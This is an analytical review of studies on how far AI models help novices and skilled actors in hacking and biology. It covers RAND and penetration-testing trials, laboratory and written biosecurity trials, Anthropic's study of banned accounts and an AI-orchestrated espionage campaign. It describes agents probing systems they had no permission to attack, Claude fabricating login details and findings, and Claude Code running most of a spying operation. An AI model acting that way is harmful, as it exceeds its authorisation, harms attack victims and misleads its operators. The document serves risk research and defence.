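The chat records also suggest why people held the models back. Before the competition, most participants told the researchers they preferred to understand a command before running it. But the median time between the assistant suggesting a command or code and the user sending back the output was 23 seconds, and users rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the chats and thought users were essentially acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent relays commands and output faster and without leaving out context.

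People who knew the subject gave the assistant hypotheses, relevant error messages and direction. Novices often sent little more than the challenge text and a request to solve it, and some of the weakest teams did so repeatedly. Those repeated requests succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. Handing over the whole task therefore worked poorly for beginners using a chat assistant in that competition, but it worked on every challenge in RAND's retest with AI agents.

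### What RAND did not test

RAND's own researchers operated Claude Code instead of repeating the human trial with agents. They used novice-style prompts, but they may have been better than a beginner at setting up the software and noticing when it was stuck. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installation daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, in part because chatbots can explain how to do it. A new trial with novices would probably find a large effect, given how little the operators had to do. Some novices might still give up before they start, and RAND's human trial suggests that novices most need help at the beginning.

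Like "The Last Ones", the challenges had no active defenders and were certain to have a solution. Someone had also chosen the target in advance. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which a test of attack alone does not measure.

They nevertheless think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Such people used to need attack code from a more skilled programmer, even for publicly known flaws, but Claude Code can now write and run that code on request. The assumption seems right for neglected systems that resemble the exercises, and at least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies. The retest is much weaker evidence about organisations that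 patch promptly and monitor their networks.

### Helping a novice or doing the work

Novices almost never completed the harder challenges. Given the retest, a novice who can start Claude Code could now presumably complete them all. Judged by results alone, that would be enormous uplift, and a victim would see no difference. But the agent would be supplying the skill, so "replacement" describes this better than "help".

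Whether a novice learns from AI or leaves the work to it matters to anyone trying to prevent attacks. A novice who learns from a chatbot keeps that knowledge after losing access to it. One participant in the university competition had no experience in any of its subjects, but kept asking the assistant for explanations, used what they had learned in later requests and solved several challenges. Someone who leaves everything to an agent may learn almost nothing, so if the developer bans their account, they will be little more capable than when they started unless they can find another agent. Bans and identity checks could therefore work better against novices who depend on agents than against people whom AI has taught, provided that no equally capable model is available without those restrictions.

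When an agent replaces the novice's work, it also changes which tests are informative. An agent's solo score was a poor guide to what a novice could achieve with AI when people had to carry out the steps themselves. If the novice only has to type a request, the agent's score should be close to what the novice can achieve, and RAND's skill tiers should matter much less. Hacking suits this kind of replacement because all of the work can happen on a computer, whereas a novice in a biology laboratory still has to handle the materials.

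The novice is then limited to what the agent can do, and a skilled person may be able to go further. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 people, each paired with someone of similar experience in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while the other had no AI. Each person had eight hours to attack a simulated network with an exposed outer zone and protected internal sections.

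Of the 20 people with the agent, 13 obtained security findings on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The agent working alone got no foothold there, although it found 22 security problems in the outer zone and outscored the average person in either group. Participants were matched in pairs, and the person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which was clearly statistically significant. Yu and colleagues could detect an effect with a quarter as many participants as RAND because the effect was larger, and probably also because they matched people in pairs and awarded points for each finding.

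All 20 people with the agent began by handing it the whole task, much as a novice would, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total. In nearly half of those interventions they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped it. The agent needed restraint because 15 of the 20 people using it ended up probing systems they had no permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 working without it. Indiscriminate probing could also be a problem for criminals, who wouldn't care about permission, because it could alert a defender.

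This looks like uplift in the ordinary sense, with the person and the agent each contributing something. But the evidence that the person was necessary is thin. Yu and colleagues report only one run of the agent alone, and an agent that could get in on half its attempts would still have a 50% chance of failing that run. A stronger model might not need the help. The results also don't show what a beginner would add. Every participant broke into the outer zone, including those without AI, so they were probably well ahead of RAND's novices. A beginner might not have known where to steer the agent once it got stuck.

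## Trials of novices in biology

A novice can leave a whole hacking exercise to an AI agent, but someone trying to cause harm with biology would need materials, equipment and a place to work, and would have to do weeks of delicate manual work. Retrying is also slower, because a failed experiment uses up supplies and days of effort, and a beginner may not know what went wrong. Specialists disagree about how much novices' lack of tacit knowledge (know-how gained mainly through practice) still protects the public now that anyone can ask a model for advice.

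By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether novices could use that ability, and researchers have since tested this with written questions and in a laboratory.

### Questions answered at a computer

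In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biosecurity questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The researchers came from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between internet search alone and search plus several frontier models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

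Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which slightly exaggerates the rise in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. That is still a large gain, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But much of the result comes from ten people who each answered many questions, and some participants already had experience testing and prompting models.

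On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, novices with AI outscored experts without it. They scored 41% against the experts' 31% on one of these tests and 28% against 22% on another. On the fourth, the experts did better, with 33% against 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, while the novices had plenty of time, so the results don't show that novices with AI can match experts in general.

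The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one test, the best model scored 49% without a human, about twice the score of novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Similarly, in the hacking trials, handing the work to agents worked better than using a chatbot. People with AI outscored the best model on another test, but that exception is doubtful because a few participants had found some of the test questions online.

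AI gave no advantage on one long task, for which the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that the models would have helped mainly by finding that paper. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere came from faster searching. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Participants were overconfident. When they were completely sure of a quiz answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks.

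Safeguards seem to have made little difference. Almost 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them, although this figure would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical work that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than a random member of the public.

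The novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers set five tasks but gave no scientific instruction. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

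The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around an expected success rate, and a companion survey had asked outsiders for forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the respondents as 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

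| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Outside forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

One fewer person succeeded in the group with AI than in the internet group, although everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate. With only nine successes in total, the trial provides little information about the size of any effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

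The other measures mostly favoured the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended nearly every session. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

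Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it makes a very large effect from the 2025 models unlikely. A modest effect seems more likely than none, and would resemble the result of the RAND cyber trial, where AI helped novices get started more than it helped them finish.

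The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A person starting with nothing would find the work harder. But a determined attacker could keep going for more than eight weeks, or ask someone for help, which the rules prohibited. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

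### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The two studies used models from the same period, so better models cannot explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. The difference is partly explained by the fact that experts write the test questions. Their questions supply the relevant facts in the right vocabulary, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the model's reply. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, similarly notes that tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday laboratory work.

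Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users on the one task with enough successes to compare them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread the chat records and laboratory notebooks and found that some of the failures had a cause other than missing tacit knowledge. Many readers had taken the laboratory result as proof that tacit knowledge still protects the public. The researchers looked at a decision that participants had to make on a computer before the manual part of one task. By the original count, 56 people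 in the AI group made the decision correctly but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed because of poor laboratory work.

The notebooks showed that many participants had started the manual work with the wrong choice, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, about double the 21% implied by the original count. The true rate for the whole group could be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

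This matters for forecasting because developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and gave better answers to poorly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. That seems right, but 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed, so better advice would have got more people to the manual stage but might not have helped them complete it.

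*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio researchers, argues that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard, because some misuse would need only basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be hard for people without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with neither a teacher nor AI. But the low completion rate for the core tasks suggests that inexperience still gives some protection. How much it gives probably depends on how many difficult steps a project has.

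Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that models could guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They based this on examples of model assistance, which cannot show how far people would have got without it. In the laboratory trial, the control group did about as well as the group with model access.

### Plans on paper

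In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading developers to have run a human trial of this kind, which compared groups of eight to ten people. A year later, Amazon published a much larger trial. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Those in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Some participants had an unreleased frontier model from the start, some had only internet search, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

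The model produced no "material" uplift in biology, and its effect there was smaller than in the other three areas. Yet the experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as at least as good as an expert's. Good instruction evidently did not make the plans much better overall.

Amazon counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. With fewer than 50 people in each biology group, a moderate gain could easily have failed to meet this definition. The radiological plans did meet it, so the method could detect uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

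Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert opinion about what would work. A plan can persuade an expert and still fail in a laboratory, which limits what even a trial of this size can establish.

All these trials recruited people with little skill in biology. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI, but none of their participants had much experience, so the review's suggestion remains largely untested.

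### Advanced users and state programmes

A state weapons programme already has laboratories, suppliers and trained staff, so the gap between knowing and doing that held back the novices should matter less to it, and it could use good advice more directly. But its specialists may already know what they would learn from the model.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, and the higher one if it could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs". Anthropic measures uplift at the lower level against the tools available in 2023. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that the model met or crossed all but one of the test thresholds for the lower level. Anthropic released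 the model with the stronger safeguards it requires at that level.

In a taxonomy of threat actors published in June, Zhang writes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help state programmes. The model's card is slightly more reassuring. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the higher threshold, but with "a substantial degree of uncertainty", and warned that a clear answer might soon be impossible. Its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so Anthropic relied on experts and small human trials.

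In one of those trials, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a new biological workflow. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, experts using the model made significantly fewer critical errors in a written protocol, but still too many for the protocol to work.

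Anthropic had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18 in the protocol trial as an important warning. It lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to do better to trigger the warning. Anthropic says the new figure better reflects the obstacles people meet when they put a protocol into practice, which fits what happened in the laboratory trial. But moving a threshold as models approach it makes the result harder for outsiders to trust.

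Twenty biologists working for three days are also a poor substitute for a state programme that can work for years. Anthropic acknowledges that its understanding of threat actors and their capabilities is limited, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. Developers mostly have to guess what a particular programme is missing, though governments may know.

Later in 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. That judgement, too, depended heavily on a few experts. An Anthropic risk report treats novel weapons as a separate threat, which makes sense because inventing one takes different expertise from following established methods.

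*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an outside test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out alone. OpenAI included the test in the model's system card, from November. If models could direct automated laboratory equipment, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter less. A simulation can test planning and decisions, but not whether the physical work would succeed.

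A closed model's safeguards matter less if an open-weight model is nearly as capable. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, according to Zhang.

Some evidence also comes from real users. WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a report on misuse that Anthropic detected between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts by unnamed actors to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts show that some people want this help, but not whether a model would have helped them more than a search engine.

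## What Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show

The trials in hacking and biology recruited volunteers who meant no harm. The developer of a closed model can also learn from malicious users, because their requests pass through its systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude in malicious cyber activity.

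Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues included only those accounts banned for cyber misuse that had enough detail about the activity to classify it. The misuse involved models that were generally available at the time. Guru and colleagues present the results as a guide to how attackers are likely to misuse more capable models in the near future, but that is a projection from what people did with weaker ones.

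### How the study classified activity

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit. It has 14 "tactics", an attacker's aims at different stages, such as researching a target, getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the known ways of achieving that aim. Anthropic summarised what each account had done, then matched the behaviour in each summary to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

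Each observation seems to be one technique linked to one account, since there were almost 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, an account that tried a technique once counts as much as one that used it daily for months. The total is not a count of attacks, and it doesn't show how many victims there were.

The labels can also mislead readers about how far an attack got. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) from Verizon, a US telecoms company, used an earlier version of the data. It explains that the classification covered both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had Claude carry it out. Someone who asked for a program to copy files from infected computers could therefore be listed under a late stage of an attack without having infected anything.

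### The AI Risk Enablement Score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

- The actor's profile is worth up to 35 points. It covers how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they seemed, what other intelligence Anthropic had on them and how they tried to avoid detection.
- The model's contribution is also worth up to 35. It depends on how far Claude could enable the harm and on how the person reached it. Claude Code and direct programming access score highest because they can automate actions.
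- Impact is worth up to 30, and combines scores from Anthropic's automatic classifiers with investigators' judgements of the actual or potential consequences.

The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. The invented scores below show the difference.

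| Account | Actor (of 35) | Model's contribution (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied, on a scale of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself | 0 | 30 | 24 | 54 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware but no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Would-be attacker who is middling in every respect | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6 |

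Multiplying would rank the middling attacker first and hide the other two completely. Adding keeps them visible, which helps a company that wants to catch criminals before they harm anyone.

But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An attack needs a willing attacker, a working method and a target, and can't happen if any one is missing. Multiplication would reflect this, but the score is a sum, so the beginner in the table scores 54 without intending to attack anyone. Similar totals can also describe very different situations, so an analyst would still need to look at the three parts. The weights are also a judgement, since nobody has shown that a point for impact should count the same as a point for intent.

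### Before and after entry

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. 67.3% used it to help write malware, and 84.4% used it to help evade detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement between machines inside a network. Four of the later stages of an attack (gaining higher privileges, lateral movement, taking data out and causing damage) together made up 8.7% of all observations.

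Anthropic's enforcement probably explains some of this, because someone banned while still writing malware can't reach the later stages on that account. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an agent working inside a network leaves a long record of commands and targets. Accounts that used one were probably easier to document and more likely to end up in the study.

Using Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised system to others in the same network, predicted a high score far better than any other activity. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Phishing and evading detection were about equally common among the highest and lowest scorers.

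The connection is partly built into the score, because someone moving around a victim's network has usually made their intent clear and already had some impact, and both earn points. Guru and colleagues tested the effect of removing assessed skill from the score, but they don't report doing the same for impact. The finding is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, because a person who is already inside a network may be hours away from doing damage.

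The number of techniques an account used was a much poorer guide to its risk. A state-sponsored spying campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The campaign stood out because Claude chained the steps together with little human help, and ATT&CK has no category for that.

### Skill and the rest of the score

Security analysts have traditionally treated technical skill as a sign of how dangerous an attacker is. In this study, assessed skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in it. Guru and colleagues took skill out of the total before making this comparison so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

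Skill also made little difference to how many techniques an account used. The least-skilled accounts averaged about 16 and the most-skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study.

The natural explanation for the weak correlation is that Claude supplied the skill. RAND's retest makes this plausible, because AI agents given novice-style prompts solved every challenge. But random errors in measuring skill could also make the correlation look weaker than it is. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who gives an agent short, lazy instructions may look like a beginner.

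The choice of accounts could also weaken it. If the most skilled and dangerous people are good at hiding, many will be missing from the data, and the skilled people who remain will look less dangerous than skilled attackers in general. All three explanations probably play a part, but the study can't separate them.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made a stronger claim about skill, arguing that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It supports this with cases of lone individuals running campaigns that would once have needed a skilled team. Anthropic selected these as its most notable cases and says they are not typical, so they are good evidence that such campaigns are possible, but not of how common they are.

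The score also doesn't measure uplift, although Guru and colleagues sometimes write as if it does. Nobody observed what these people would have achieved without Claude. A programmer who could have written the malware alone in two days might get the same points for Claude's contribution as a beginner who could never have written it.

### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. This 23-point rise is too large to put down to chance. If the accounts were split evenly, with 416 in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points.

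Nearly all of the accounts rated "medium risk or above" were medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. The change was therefore mostly from low to medium risk.

A fairly small rise in scores could have caused it. Most accounts were low in the first half and medium in the second, so the boundary between the two is probably near the middle of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but reasonable figure, a rise of about 6 points in the average would be enough to move the share from 33% to 56%.

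The ways people used Claude changed much less. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Looking for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues write that the growth in risk was concentrated among people using Claude for hands-on work such as lateral movement. But if the accounts were split evenly between the halves, about 94 more would have reached medium risk in the second half than in the first, and only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year. Other work inside networks may explain some of the difference, but seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how stable the overall mix of uses was.

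Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 medium-risk and 2,000 low-risk attackers use Claude in each half-year. In the first half-year, Anthropic catches and documents 10% of each group, which gives 100 medium-risk and 200 low-risk accounts, so 33% are medium-risk. In the second, better detection lets it catch 25% of the medium-risk attackers but still 10% of the low-risk ones, which gives 250 and 200 accounts. The medium-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

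Better detection could also raise the scores directly. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the risk rating, and the impact part of the score draws on Anthropic's classifiers. After a classifier improves, an account could therefore score higher than one that behaved the same way six months earlier.

Some of the rise is probably real. Models improved a lot over that year, and RAND's results suggest that people with little skill could do far more with an agent at the end of the year than with a chatbot at the start. The figures can't show how much of the rise came from this improvement. Anthropic's shorter summary calls the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. That wording fits the evidence better than the full study's suggestion that AI is helping attackers run increasingly sophisticated operations more easily.

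Guru and colleagues also say that more and more people are using AI for cyber operations, but the accounts they chose to study can't establish this. Anthropic first gave Verizon eleven months of data with 793 accounts, an average of 72 a month. Extending the data to twelve months added only 39. Unfinished investigations may explain the low figure, but it doesn't indicate growth.

### Who is missing

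To appear in the study, an attacker had to use Claude, get noticed, get banned and leave enough evidence to classify. These conditions exclude some kinds of attacker more than others. An intelligence agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company. A careful criminal may divide the work into requests that each look harmless. A hobbyist may give up after the first refusal and leave almost nothing to analyse. Others may prefer a rival's model.

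All misuse data from AI companies has this selection problem. A larger sample collected the same way would not solve it, because it would still include only the attackers that the company's methods can catch.

It's unclear how much of Anthropic's enforcement the study covers, because the company publishes totals for bans of every kind, with no separate figure for cyber misuse. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half. The 832 accounts equal fewer than one in 1,700 of the second-half bans. Most of the other bans probably had nothing to do with hacking, since the total includes, for example, bans of people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

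In the first half of 2026 the total reached 11.4 million, according to a later edition from Anthropic. The later totals cover more kinds of violation than the first one, so the totals do not form a consistent series. But they suggest that enforcement changed a lot around the time of the study, which makes comparing one half-year with the next riskier.

Some bans are also mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, or about one in nine. The error rate among the 832 is probably much lower, because the company had detailed evidence on each. Still, people who test their clients' security with permission routinely use many of the techniques in ATT&CK, and Anthropic now directs some of that work through a verification programme.

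The study does not give the total number of Claude users, so it cannot show how common misuse is. If the number of users doubled in a year while the number of attackers rose by half, a smaller share of users would be attackers.

Guru and colleagues call each account an "actor", but an account isn't always one person. Anthropic's September report describes attackers who used stolen keys to work through a legitimate customer's account, so their activity looked like the customer's. One operation can also use many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an effort to copy Claude's abilities that used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A hacking group could spread its work across accounts in the same way, though that effort was not a hacking campaign. If some of the 832 accounts belonged to the same people, the results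 represent fewer attackers than they seem to.

The published results also don't separate hobbyists from criminal groups or state agencies, so they can't show which types of attacker in RAND's table gained most, even among those who used Claude. Verizon sorts the attackers in its breach records by type, and organised criminals dominate, while state-affiliated groups appear in close to 15% of cases. But those records come from victims, who often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

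Outsiders can't easily check the scores. Anthropic designed the scale, its classifiers and investigators supplied the inputs, and its own model graded the attackers' skill. The company has reasons to want the threat to look serious, because it promotes its safeguards and its tools for defenders, though reports of criminals using Claude are also bad publicity. A more convincing test would have outside analysts score a sample of the original records without knowing which half of the year each came from. If their scores still showed the rise from 33% to 56%, changes in scoring would no longer be a likely explanation, but changes in who got caught still could be.

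### Verizon's reading of the same data

Verizon published its report on 19 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's study. Unlike Anthropic, Verizon had a separate collection of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, which it used to look for effects on victims.

Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that phishing started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. That share should have grown if AI had made phishing much more effective. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write decent English without making their messages more successful against organisations. AI may still help with fraud against individuals, which the breach records don't cover. AI-supported phishing could therefore be as widespread as ENISA's 80% figure suggests without working any better. However, a steady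 share doesn't rule out a rise in the number of phishing breaches, because every other kind could have risen too.

The figures for software flaws look more worrying. Exploiting them made up 32% of the AI-assisted ways in, and in Verizon's breach records it became the most common way in overall, at 31%. Verizon calls this concerning but doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Its breach data ends in November 2025, and attackers were exploiting more flaws in a year when organisations were also slower to fix them, with the median time to fix a critical flaw completely rising from 32 days to 43. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), was less careful and put the new ranking in the same sentence as "AI accelerating attacks from months to hours".

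Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known program. Verizon concluded that the main effect of AI was "currently operational", meaning attackers were automating and scaling up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

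Verizon's reading is more cautious than Anthropic's and better supported, because Verizon compared the misuse data with outside information. Both readings can be right, since an attacker can become more dangerous by doing familiar things faster. A familiar technique can also be new to the person using it. If 55 existing programs do a job, AI adds little for a professional who could pick one and adapt it, but it may add a lot for a beginner who couldn't get any of them to work.

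Verizon points out that its test had no place for a completely new method. Every observation had to fit a category in ATT&CK, so "rare" could only mean uncommon among known techniques. Verizon also warns that its conclusion might be obsolete by publication. Its data on Claude accounts stopped in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack.

Verizon listed three things to watch: how many attackers present a higher risk, how many get help with a wider range of techniques, and whether they begin to do things that defenders can't yet detect well. Anthropic's study covered the first two in June. The share of higher-risk attackers had risen, though that finding is subject to the doubts about detection, and the range of techniques had not widened. The third will be hard to track until the catalogue has categories for what AI agents do on their own. Anthropic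 says it is discussing such additions with MITRE.

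## Four cyber operations by different kinds of attacker

Anthropic's study of banned accounts shows what attackers asked Claude to do, but little about what happened to their victims. Public reports give more detail about four operations: one by a Chinese state-sponsored group, one by criminals, one by an individual in China, and one by unidentified attackers who got into government systems in Taiwan. The reports all come from companies that sell AI or security products. These companies have some of the best evidence outside government, but they also gain from publicity, and most presented their case as a first of some kind.

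### GTG-1002 and Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude Code, its commercial programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group later received the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

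The report gives no evidence for the attribution. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The targets would suit an intelligence agency, but criminals also attack banks and technology companies. Anthropic could see account details and working patterns that it may have good reasons not to publish. The attribution may well be right, but outsiders cannot verify it.

Human operators chose the targets and built the software that ran the attacks, as Anthropic explains in a shorter summary. The software divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested ways in. After a break-in, Claude collected login details, moved to other machines and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators decided when to move from research to attack, whether to use stolen login details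 and what data to take. They also seem to have handed their access to other teams, who could continue the spying.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. Claude's share looks at least as large when measured by time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack, or about 1% to 14% of the total time. These figures don't seem to include building the software. They also give every task equal importance, though five minutes spent choosing a target may affect the outcome more than hours spent listing machines.

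Claude also made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The size of the obstacle probably depends on the task, because software can test whether a password works but can less easily check whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence agency.

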